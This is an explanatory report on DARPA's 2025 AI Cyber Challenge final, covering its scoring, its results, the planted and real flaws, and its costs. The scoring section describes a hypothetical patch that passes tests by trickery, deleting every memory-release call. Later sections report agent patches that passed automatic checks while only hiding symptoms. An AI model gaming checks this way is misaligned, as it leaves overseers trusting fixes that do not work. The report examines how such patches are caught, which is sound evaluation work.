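# The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025: the headline results and what they measure

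## How the final worked and who won

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for computer systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. The contest dealt with open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which many banks, utilities and hospitals depend on. In the announcement of the results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), DARPA's director said the agency held the contest because current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow and expensive, and too few people can do the work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied technical support and credits for their language models, and Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation advised.

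Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Together the seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how they did it, based on the competition database and the teams' source code. Members of three finalist teams, including the winning one, helped write the paper, as did staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest with DARPA.

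### What a system had to do alone

Each team entered one cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities on its own. The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Three unscored practice rounds, in April, May and June 2025, let organisers and teams test their own systems for faults. DARPA scheduled the only scored round for 26 June, and Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) reported on 2 July that it had begun.

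When the round opened, DARPA revoked every team's access to the cloud account in which its system ran. From then on, a CRS could reach little besides the competition's server, a set of approved commercial language models and whatever it needed to build the code under test. Much of the final ranking resulted from this loss of access, because engineers could not log in to fix failures, for example by restarting a process that ran out of memory on the second day.

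Each challenge gave a system the source code of a real project, usually modified, with a time limit and a standard set of tools for building and testing it. In a full scan, the system had to search the whole code base. In a delta scan, it received a code base and a recent change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. The flaws had to be in C or Java code. The organisers had planted most of them in their copies of the projects, but systems could also score for real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

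Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes input to the code under test. Harnesses are used for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. For the contest, DARPA defined a vulnerability as something that causes a crash reachable through a harness. Security engineers use the word more broadly. A missing permission check that no harness could turn into a crash earned no points, however dangerous it might be in use.

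All seven systems ran fuzzers in parallel. According to Zhang and colleagues, five of them also had language-model agents that examined suspicious places in the code and tried to trigger the flaw, usually by writing a short Python script to generate the input. All the systems repaired flaws in much the same way. They generated a change, rebuilt the project, reran the crashing input, ran the project's tests if the system used them, and tried again if anything failed.

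### The four kinds of submission

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that shows a flaw exists by making the program fail. The system sent the input, named the harness and specified how to build it, and the organisers tried to reproduce the crash. Several PoVs often triggered the same underlying flaw, in which case only the last one a team had sent could score.

A patch is a change to the source code that removes a flaw and keeps the program working. The organisers applied each patch, rebuilt the project and ran the functional tests. For each flaw, they also pooled the PoVs of all seven teams with their own, and a patch counted only if it stopped every crash in the pool. A patch that handled only the input its own system had found could therefore fail on a rival's input. Teams could also submit patches for flaws they had not triggered. Reviewers could reject patches that passed the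 tests by trickery. DARPA's example was fixing a double-free bug, in which a program releases the same memory twice, by deleting every call that releases memory.

In the third task, called SARIF assessment, the organisers sent reports of possible flaws, and the system had to determine whether each one described a real flaw. SARIF is a standard format for reports from code-analysis tools, which raise many false alarms. The final included 13 of these reports, eight of them valid.

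A bundle links submissions about the same flaw, the way a maintainer would want to receive them. To earn points, it must include at least two of a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report.

### How the points added up

A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a SARIF assessment up to 1. All three lost value with time, by a factor that fell in a straight line from 1 at the start of the challenge to 0.5 at the deadline:

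time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

For a SARIF assessment the clock started when the organisers sent the report, so a late report did not put anyone at a disadvantage.

A bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half the sum of their separate scores. Adding the right SARIF report brought a bonus of 3 points if the bundle held both a PoV and a patch, 2 if it held only a patch and 1 if it held only a PoV. The most a bundle could earn was 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. A wrong link made the score negative, and Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7. Taken literally, DARPA's published formula gives a worst case of −4, because it sets the SARIF bonus to zero if any link is wrong. One team's Java bundles had a negative total.

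The organisers added up the points for a challenge and multiplied them by a measure of accuracy:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. PoVs that did not reproduce counted as inaccurate, as did patches that failed to build, fixed nothing or repeated an earlier patch. Wrong or superseded SARIF verdicts and wrong bundles also counted as inaccurate. Two common kinds of failure did not affect r: extra PoVs for a flaw the team had already proved, and patches that built but failed the functional tests. DARPA excluded these patches because developers in ordinary work also push a change, see the tests fail and push again.

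Suppose that in a six-hour challenge, a system submits a PoV after one hour, a patch for the same flaw after three hours, and a correct bundle of the two.

| Submission | Time remaining | Time factor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV after 1 hour | 5 of 6 hours | 0.5 + 5/12 = 0.917 | 2 × 0.917 = 1.83 |
| Patch after 3 hours | 3 of 6 hours | 0.5 + 3/12 = 0.75 | 6 × 0.75 = 4.50 |
| Bundle of the two | – | – | 0.5 × (1.83 + 4.50) = 3.17 |
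| Sum | | | 9.50 |

If the system sends nothing else, r is 1, the multiplier is 1 and the challenge score is 9.50. If it also sends three patches that fix nothing, three of its six submissions are accurate, so r is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, and the score falls by 0.59 points to 8.91.

The penalty for inaccuracy was light. The loss was one part in ten thousand at 90 per cent accuracy and 13 per cent at 40 per cent accuracy, and it reached about a third only at 25 per cent. Submitting a doubtful patch was therefore often worth the risk, since it might earn 4.5 points, and more with a bundle. The rules rewarded repair heavily. A system that proved the flaw in the example but never fixed it would have earned 1.83 points, less than a fifth of the full amount.

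### Scores, prizes and the release of the code

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won. Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, came second, and Theori, a group of AI researchers and security professionals in the United States and South Korea, came third. Carney's slides from the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, break the scores down by type of submission. The components in the table are the points before the accuracy multiplier, so their sum minus the final score is what each team lost to inaccuracy.

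| Team | Final score | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accurate submissions | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 91.27% | 0.42 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 89.33% | 0.64 |
| Theori | 210.68 | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 44.44% | 16.32 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 53.77% | 13.51 |
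| Shellphish | 135.89 | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 94.83% | 0.12 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 89.23% | 0.33 |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 42.86% | 1.14 |

DARPA announced that the winner was best at finding flaws, patching them and pairing flaws with patches, and that it also had the highest rate of accurate submissions. The slides support the first three claims but show that Shellphish was more accurate.

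First place paid $4 million, second $3 million and third $1.5 million, for a total of $8.5 million in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC* web page puts the prizes for the whole programme at $29.5 million, including $7 million for small businesses in the opening phase. The remaining $14 million went to the seven finalists, who each received $2 million after the semifinal, according to Trail of Bits (2025). ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million at the final for teams that integrate their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, including hospital systems. Team Atlanta said it would donate half of its prize to a laboratory at Georgia Tech, partly to keep its system running on open-source projects.

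DARPA (2024) told the finalists that they had to agree to release their systems to compete and accept prizes. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish published theirs on the day of the announcement, and the other three had release dates later in August. All seven had been released by 22 September, according to the notes to a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). According to the slides, the competition's data would be released in October 2025, once the maintainers of the affected projects had been told about the real flaws, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for DARPA's official release. The published code also needs more work before it is a practical tool. Team Atlanta warned that the competition version of its system, Atlantis, needs a substantial cloud installation, and began work on a version for a single workstation.

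### Why the teams finished in this order

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits. Of the gap of about 173 points, 71 came from bundles, 70 from patches, 27 from proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and 5 from SARIF assessments. Because a bundle's score includes half the value of its patch again, Team Atlanta's leads in bundles and patches both come mostly from repairing more vulnerabilities.

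It also kept repairing for longer. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues plotted when each team earned its points. Team Atlanta scored in all seven. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up early on but levelled off after the third and fourth phases respectively, and Lacrosse scored only in the early phases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability, a system's ability to keep running, accounts for most of the differences in score.

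A score could also have stayed flat because a working system met challenges it couldn't solve. That seems unlikely in the later phases, where a working CRS should have scored some points. Those phases included projects whose planted flaws an ordinary fuzzer could find, because the organisers meant them to test patching and recognising duplicate crashes. The winners' part in the study calls for some caution, although its conclusion that reliability mattered more than clever technique is hardly a boast.

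It is much less certain why the two systems faded. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation a likely hypothesis, because the systems were large and highly parallel and the teams had sent the organisers only selected logs. They suspect the cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which appeared in the third phase. Its 47 compiled harnesses take up 20.9 gigabytes in total and, according to the study, the challenge required about a terabyte of disk space for compiled files. A system that did not manage its disk space carefully could have crashed. Theori's logs also show language-model activity on first-phase challenges during the third phase, so its system may have failed to clean up after finished work, though nobody has confirmed either explanation.

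The evidence for some of the other teams is better because it comes from their own post-mortems. Lacrosse traced its collapse to the machine that scheduled all its work, which ran out of memory and never recovered. The system's only result for the round was more than 1,200 PoVs for the same planted flaw. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned more PoV points than anyone except Team Atlanta but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. Patches were worth three times as much as PoVs, so the team finished sixth. Shellphish reported several faults, including a misconfigured budget for language models.

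Even the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, silently did nothing on the Java challenges drawn from Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents. Team Atlanta also described a problem it noticed hours before the deadline. Atlantis skipped files with "fuzz" in their path, to avoid patching harnesses by mistake, and in the last integration test the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. The same naming in the final would have switched off patching altogether, but the projects there did not carry the prefix. To guard against such failures, the team built Atlantis as several largely independent systems, with separate bug finders for C, for Java and for both, so that one could fail without stopping the others. The scoring record fits well with the idea that this design helped, though no one has rerun the contest without it.

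Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, which left Theori 8.7 points behind. If Theori had lost less than 7.6 points, it would have finished second and received twice the prize money.

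The overall accuracy rate is only a rough guide to these losses, because the multiplier applies to each challenge separately and the loss therefore depends on where the errors fall. Applying Theori's 44 per cent accuracy to its whole total would give a loss of almost 22 points, more than it actually lost. The same calculation gives a loss of less than 8 points for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which actually lost 13.5. Zhang and colleagues found that both teams had sent bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges and had done reasonably well on the others.

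To explain the bursts, Team Atlanta pointed to Theori's willingness to patch flaws it had not proved. Theori got three correct patches this way, but Team Atlanta had debated taking the same risk with its own system and decided against it. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the bursts came from generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the only teams that submitted patches without a PoV (Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) were also the only ones whose systems did not work out a minimal set of patches before submitting. These teams had the three lowest accuracy rates in the final.

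## Vulnerabilities found and patched

At the awards ceremony, Carney announced that the seven systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA later lowered the number planted to 63 after the competition administrator reviewed the count, according to an editor's note under its announcement. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the rates rose to 86 and 68 per cent, and the number of planted vulnerabilities that no system found fell from 16 to nine. The note gives no reason for the change.

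The corrected announcement still contains two slips. It refers to the final's "63 challenges", but there were 48 scored challenges and 63 planted flaws. It also says the teams patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 per cent of the 54 they identified.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found, as first announced | 54 / 70 | 77% |
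| Found, corrected | 54 / 63 | 86% |
| Patched, as first announced | 43 / 70 | 61% |
| Patched, corrected | 43 / 63 | 68% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 43 / 54 | 80% |

All these figures combine the results of the seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any system proved it and as patched if any system repaired it, so no single system achieved these totals. Trail of Bits, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19. The other teams' figures can be calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published.

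| Team | Flaws proved | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 |

These counts include real flaws as well as planted ones, because both could score. Team Atlanta's 43 included more real flaws than any other team found, so it found less than 68 per cent (43 of 63) of the planted flaws.

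### What the organisers planted

Of the 63 planted flaws, 40 were in C code and 23 in Java. Full scans had 33 of them and delta scans had 30. The flaws covered 34 types of weakness, including memory corruption, command injection and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into reaching files outside the folder it should stay in. Wireshark alone had 12 flaws. Two Java libraries, PDFBox and Apache POI, together had 16 of the 23 Java flaws, so the Java results depend heavily on how the systems performed on those two libraries.

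The organisers wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand. They took ideas from past vulnerabilities but did not copy them, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. A small number were genuine flaws rather than planted ones. The organisers came across some of these while preparing the contest and took others from unreported findings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

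*AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's maintainer on the blog daniel.haxx.se, describes the six flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. One copied a header from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Others were in code for invented network protocols, one of them named "totallyfineprotocl" [sic]. The maintainer, who had seen only part of the code, thought all six were fairly straightforward and suspected that many current tools would find them, but acknowledged that other projects might have had harder ones.

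Yet all seven systems failed on two of those six. A flaw that is easy to see in the source code can be hard to trigger. In both cases, the input had to pass through a chain of transformations, such as encryption followed by re-encoding, before it reached the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to small language-model errors that accumulated along the chain.

### How much ordinary fuzzing could find

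Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on all 63 flaws to learn which ones needed more than standard methods. They used one from Team Atlanta's system, without language models, and gave it 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. Over three runs, it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C and four of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34.

The test favoured the fuzzer by running it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw. The finalists did not know which harnesses those were, and one project had 55. But a longer run or better starting inputs might have found more flaws, so 34 is only a rough measure of how many were easy to find.

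Java was harder partly because the Java programs mostly expected highly structured input, such as XML documents, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly, and the sample inputs available for the Java projects were poorer.

The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where systems can focus on a recent code change. These finds were probably due mostly to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on basic fuzzing and language models to find bugs, and each found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. Two other teams added a traditional technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it didn't help them find any delta-scan flaws that teams without it missed. The role of language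 models is an inference, because nobody has rerun the systems with individual parts switched off.

One of the PDFBox flaws shows what a language model can add to fuzzing. A fuzzer alters existing inputs more or less at random and keeps the ones that reach new code. This works poorly when a program first decompresses its input, because almost any random change to compressed data makes it unreadable. A language model can read the code, work out what the decompressed data must contain, and write a script that builds and compresses it.

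Since the finalists found 54 flaws in all, 32 of them must have been among the fuzzer's 34. That leaves seven that neither found, the two in curl and five in Java. The Java ones appear to be in PDFBox, where a single harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or exhaust its memory. Once a fuzzer finds an easily reached hang, it keeps triggering that hang and never gets to the code beyond. Hangs also look alike in the logs, so systems mistook different flaws for duplicates. No team had its system temporarily repair the first hang to search past it.

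By the same arithmetic, the finalists together found between 36 and 38 of the 40 C flaws, at least 90 per cent, and between 16 and 18 of the 23 Java flaws, at most 78 per cent. DARPA called the success rates in the two languages similar, which overstates how close they were for finding flaws.

### When a patch counts as correct

Patches are harder to count than discoveries because a patched program can stop crashing and still behave incorrectly. Under DARPA's rules, the organisers tested each patch separately on the original code, and patches could not alter the harness or the tests. The organisers could also add their own tests, and a system might have no standard way to run the tests before submitting a patch.

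Pooling the PoVs made this check stricter than most, but how strict depended on the flaw. A patch had to stop every PoV the systems had found for a flaw, so a narrow repair could pass if there was only one. The functional tests covered only behaviour that someone had thought to test. The rules did not specify how strict the human review after the round would be. In slides for a DEF CON talk, o2lab, a group behind one of the finalists, listed more robust patch validation among the things the field should work on next.

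Zhang and colleagues measured how much automatic checks can miss. They gave every flaw, with a working PoV and the crash report, to two simple patching agents. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 Anthropic model that the finalists could also have used. One agent, MultiRetrieval, came from Team Atlanta's system and does little more than search the code and write a patch. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Each agent had three runs per flaw and up to three patches per run. Two experts reviewed the patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the tests.

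| Agent | Patches that passed automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Flaws correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 of 63 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 of 63 |

MultiRetrieval's patches passed the automatic checks for nine out of ten flaws, but the reviewers found that it had repaired only about half of the flaws.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Agents often dealt with an infinite loop, for example, by setting a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. The right fix for one flaw in a library for unpacking archives was to check where symbolic links pointed, but an agent's patch rewrote the links. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges.

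Some of DARPA's 43 repairs could be wrong in the same way. The evidence doesn't show how many, because Zhang and colleagues used the finalists' competition results and did not re-evaluate the systems. They report that 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' patches were incorrect. These figures count only the patches that the contest itself judged inaccurate, so they don't measure hidden errors in the patches that scored. Each of the 43 flaws had a patch that passed the contest's checks, which were stricter than the automatic checks in the agent experiment but may have been more lenient than its reviewers.

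### How hard the repairs were

Together the two agents fixed 36 flaws. For most of them, the crash report pointed to the faulty code and the fix was well known, such as adding a missing length check. To fix a few of the planted flaws, an agent only had to delete an artificial backdoor marked with the word "flag".

The finalists patched 16 flaws that neither agent fixed. For several of these, the agents wrote patches that looked right but were incomplete. For two memory errors, for example, they repaired the code where the program crashed instead of the shared function that contained the fault. The agents had the advantage of receiving a proof of vulnerability for every flaw, while the finalists had to find their own. But the agents had the disadvantage of also having to satisfy the expert reviewers.

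The agents, in turn, fixed nine flaws that no finalist fixed. Zhang and colleagues think the finalists' patching methods were usually good enough to fix these and blame practical problems, such as a missing PoV or too many jobs at once. For example, Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and in one Wireshark challenge it spent most of that time building the program.

By these counts, 11 flaws received no valid patch from any team. Seven were in Java, and four of those were infinite loops. Patching systems rely on the crash report to locate the fault, and a program that hangs gives them little information about where it is. Another flaw involved a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that took extremely long to process certain inputs. To repair it, a system had to reason about the worst possible input, which the language models could not do reliably.

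Zhang and colleagues conclude that the final rewarded covering many real projects more than solving very hard problems. They think a system that reliably applied just the fuzzer and the simple agents could have finished in the top three. The 86 and 68 per cent figures are therefore good evidence of how the systems performed on a varied set of flaws, about half of them fairly easy, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on difficult ones.

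### Newer models on the same flaws

In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta tested newer coding agents on the 63 flaws. Their *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares ten combinations of four agents and five models, all with default settings and a working PoV for each flaw. Human review showed that the best combination fixed about 45 flaws (71 per cent) and the weakest about 36 (57 per cent). The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Claude Code with the older model had fixed 33 flaws over three runs, while each new combination had only one run, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

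The best result is slightly above the 43 flaws that the seven finalists patched in total, but the finalists had found only 54 of the flaws, and their patches had to withstand rival teams' PoVs. Still, about half a year after the final, an off-the-shelf tool nearly matched the combined repair record of seven purpose-built systems.

Wrong patches that passed the automatic checks remained common, at about 20 per cent for the best combination and 40 per cent for the weakest. Team Atlanta examined 145 of them. The most common faults were changing the program's normal behaviour (55 cases) and treating the symptom instead of the cause (38 cases). In a challenge based on Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols instead of disabling it, which was the correct repair. Having a model choose among patches from several agents helped. With three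 candidates per flaw, this usually did at least as well as the best single agent.

*Prism* (2026) reports that the Prism system, designed specifically for patching, fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws (84 per cent), including 13 of the 21 where the code that needed changing did not appear in the crash report. This set is larger than the final's 63 flaws, so the rate is not directly comparable with Team Atlanta's.

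### Real flaws

Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find real ones. This explains why a curl challenge was listed with "0 vulnerabilities", which had made curl's maintainer wonder whether it was a trick question.

In August 2025 DARPA reported that the teams had found 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, probably the one in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, that Carney's slides label a "replay". The teams also produced 11 patches, all for Java code, including three without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Neither DARPA nor Carney explained why there were none for C. A success rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained.

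Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues report 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*, a May 2026 article from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helped report the flaws to the affected projects. None of these sources explains the differences. According to Carney's slides, more information would follow once disclosure was complete, so the 18 may have been provisional. This is a guess, but further checking could have confirmed more crashes or split one flaw into several.

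Before the final, DARPA had promised to disclose real flaws according to the Linux Foundation's practices. The security company Ada Logics first reproduced all 27 issues, to spare maintainers the unreliable reports that many of them now receive. Ada Logics, Kudu Dynamics and OSTIF then contacted the maintainers privately and sent them PoVs and advice on repairs. In several cases the maintainers also got a patch that one of the systems had written. The three organizations kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

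Not all 27 were security problems. Apache POI's developers, for instance, warn users to expect any exception when the library processes a document, so they don't regard an input that merely causes an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other issues, but the affected project had not fixed it. Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given them the fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs.

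Woeste does not break the 27 down into flaws that maintainers accepted, rejected or fixed. The 27 are therefore failures that Ada Logics could reproduce, and fewer are confirmed vulnerabilities. Disclosure was slow. In October 2025 curl's maintainer was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans, and Zhang and colleagues described disclosure as still under way in 2026.

Maintainers' verdicts are clearer for flaws the teams found after the contest. According to Woeste, the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects; nine have been fixed and eight more confirmed.

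## Length, scale and cost of the runs

The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, just under six days, according to the competition database that Zhang and colleagues analysed. A competitor, lkmidas (2025), blogged that systems had to keep running for up to ten days, which may have been the planned maximum.

Carney's slides list 53 challenges from 28 repositories, while Zhang and colleagues list 48 from 24. The counts are compatible because five of the 53 challenges came without a harness, and DARPA used them for unscored research. Four of the five came from repositories that appeared nowhere else in the final, and the fifth came from OpenSSL, a cryptography library that also had a scored challenge.

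The scored challenges were 16 full scans with a limit of 12 hours each and 32 delta scans with a limit of six. These limits add up to 384 hours, so on average a system had between two and three scored challenges open at once and had to divide its computers among them. The projects had 301 harnesses in total.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that DARPA gave each team four hours of cloud computing time for the final. That can't be right, since even the shortest challenge stayed open for six hours. The number probably comes from the 2024 semifinal, where systems had four hours per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

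The seven systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models, an average of nearly four per second over the whole round. The average query cost about 4 cents, but the cost varied widely between teams. Trail of Bits paid $21,100 for over 100,000 queries, or about 21 cents each if its total was close to 100,000. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much work the models did.

### The 54 million lines of code

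DARPA reported that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The project sizes given by Zhang and colleagues add up to 9.6 million lines across the 24 scored projects, about half of them in Wireshark. Counting each project once for every challenge that used it raises the total to 43 million.

| Project | Lines in one copy (millions) | Scored challenges | Lines across all challenges (millions) |
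|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | 4.90 | 7 | 34.31 |
| Mongoose | 0.36 | 4 | 1.46 |
| FreeRDP | 0.46 | 3 | 1.37 |
| curl | 0.24 | 5 | 1.20 |
| The other 20 projects | 3.67 | 29 | 4.72 |
| Total | 9.63 | 48 | 43.05 |

DARPA therefore almost certainly counted repeated copies, although it has not explained its method. The remaining 11 million lines could come from the five unscored challenges and a broader definition of a line. Zhang and colleagues left out comments, blank lines and code in secondary languages. DARPA seems to have included at least some of these, because according to Carney's slides one team scored on a repository of more than 5 million lines, and the largest repository in Zhang and colleagues' study has 4.9 million.

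"Analysed" also overstates what the systems had to do with much of this code. Six of the seven Wireshark challenges were delta scans, and those six account for 29 million of the 43 million lines. The changes under examination totalled only 3,072 lines. A system still needed the surrounding code to build the program and to work out how an input could reach the flaw, but it didn't have to search all of it. The full scans, which did require a system to search all the code, covered a little over 8 million lines.

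### The 45-minute average

DARPA also announced that teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, gave the same average on DARPA's podcast as the time "to find, to patch a vulnerability". DARPA did not specify in the announcement when the timing began, and neither did Fisher.

The seven teams earned 534 points for 99 accurate patches, an average of 5.40 out of a possible 6 points per patch, which corresponds to a time factor of 0.90. A patch with that factor arrives after 20 per cent of the time limit, which is 72 minutes for a six-hour delta scan and almost two and a half hours for a full scan.

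The average time for accurate patches, measured from the opening of the challenge, was therefore probably well over an hour. This calculation assumes that all 99 patches scored. If only about 95 did, the average could have been 45 minutes, but only if nearly all of them were for delta scans. DARPA may instead have started the clock when a system found the flaw, or left out patches for real flaws.

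Whenever the clock starts, the average covers only patches that teams submitted, so it leaves out any time the systems spent on flaws that none of them could patch.

### What the teams spent

Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and $50,000 for commercial language models. Under DARPA's rules, nothing a system submitted after exceeding either budget would count, but no team exceeded one. According to Carney's slides, the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, 38 per cent of the $945,000 available to them. They spent $82,000 of this on language models, which leaves about $277,000 for computing.

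Zhang and colleagues break the spending down by team. Their total is about $355,500, slightly below DARPA's. The computing costs agree, so the difference is in spending on language models, which they put at $78,800. No source explains the difference, but the organisers calculated model spending from usage data that the systems themselves sent, which may have been incomplete.

The last two columns of the table combine the study's spending figures with the final scores and the numbers of accurate patches.

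| Team | Computing | Models | Total | Points per $1,000 | Spending per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.8 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 5.5 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 6.6 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.0 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.4 | $5,300 |
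| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.6 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.2 | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits spent $181 per point, an efficiency it called remarkable. Theori spent $151 per point and also received DARPA's award for spending the least per vulnerability patched.

These ratios need careful interpretation because, under the rules, teams gained nothing from unspent money and might earn points by spending it on a slightly better chance of a patch. Team Atlanta set out to use its whole budget and sized its machines for each challenge accordingly. It used 87 per cent of its computing budget and 59 per cent of its model budget, the largest shares of any team. Its lower number of points per dollar is therefore unsurprising for a team trying to win.

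Failures also distort the cost comparison. Lacrosse spent little because its system failed early, and a submission bug makes 42-b3yond-6ug's patches look extremely expensive. Shellphish's misconfigured budget may explain why it spent only $2,900 on models.

Spending on models closely follows the final ranking. Zhang and colleagues note that only Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain would have to swap places for the two orders to match. Spending on computing does not follow the ranking, and Trail of Bits came second with the second-smallest computing bill. Trail of Bits concluded that language models are "money well-spent". That may well be true, but seven teams are a small sample, and success may partly have caused the higher spending. A system that keeps working and finding flaws makes more model queries, because every flaw it proves starts a new round of patching.

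About 70 per cent of the model spending went to Anthropic and 25 per cent to OpenAI. DARPA charged the teams' budgets at the providers' public prices, so an ordinary customer would have paid about the same at the time. Teams that ran their own models had to do so on Azure, so that cost counted as computing rather than model spending.

### What the $152 measures

The best-known cost figure from the final is $152, which DARPA has described in several ways. In the announcement, it is the average cost "per competition task". Fisher called it the cost per successful task. Carney's slide defines it most fully, as the cost per task success, where a success is a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle.

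The announcement's wording is the most misleading, because DARPA's rules also use "task" for a challenge sent to a system. Seven systems received 53 challenges each, for a total of 371 attempts. Dividing $359,000 by 371 gives an average cost of about $970 per attempt, more than six times the average the announcement seems to give.

Under Carney's definition, $152 is the cost of one successful scoring step. A system that proves a flaw exists, patches it and bundles the proof with the patch has completed three steps, which at $152 each would cost $456. Correctly identifying a warning as a false alarm also counts as a success, though it neither finds nor repairs a flaw.

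Even by this definition, the $152 figure is hard to reproduce. Spending $359,000 at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published imply only about 430 correct submissions: 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 38 SARIF assessments and 91 bundles. That is roughly $830 per success, or about $190 even when counting only the $82,000 spent on models.

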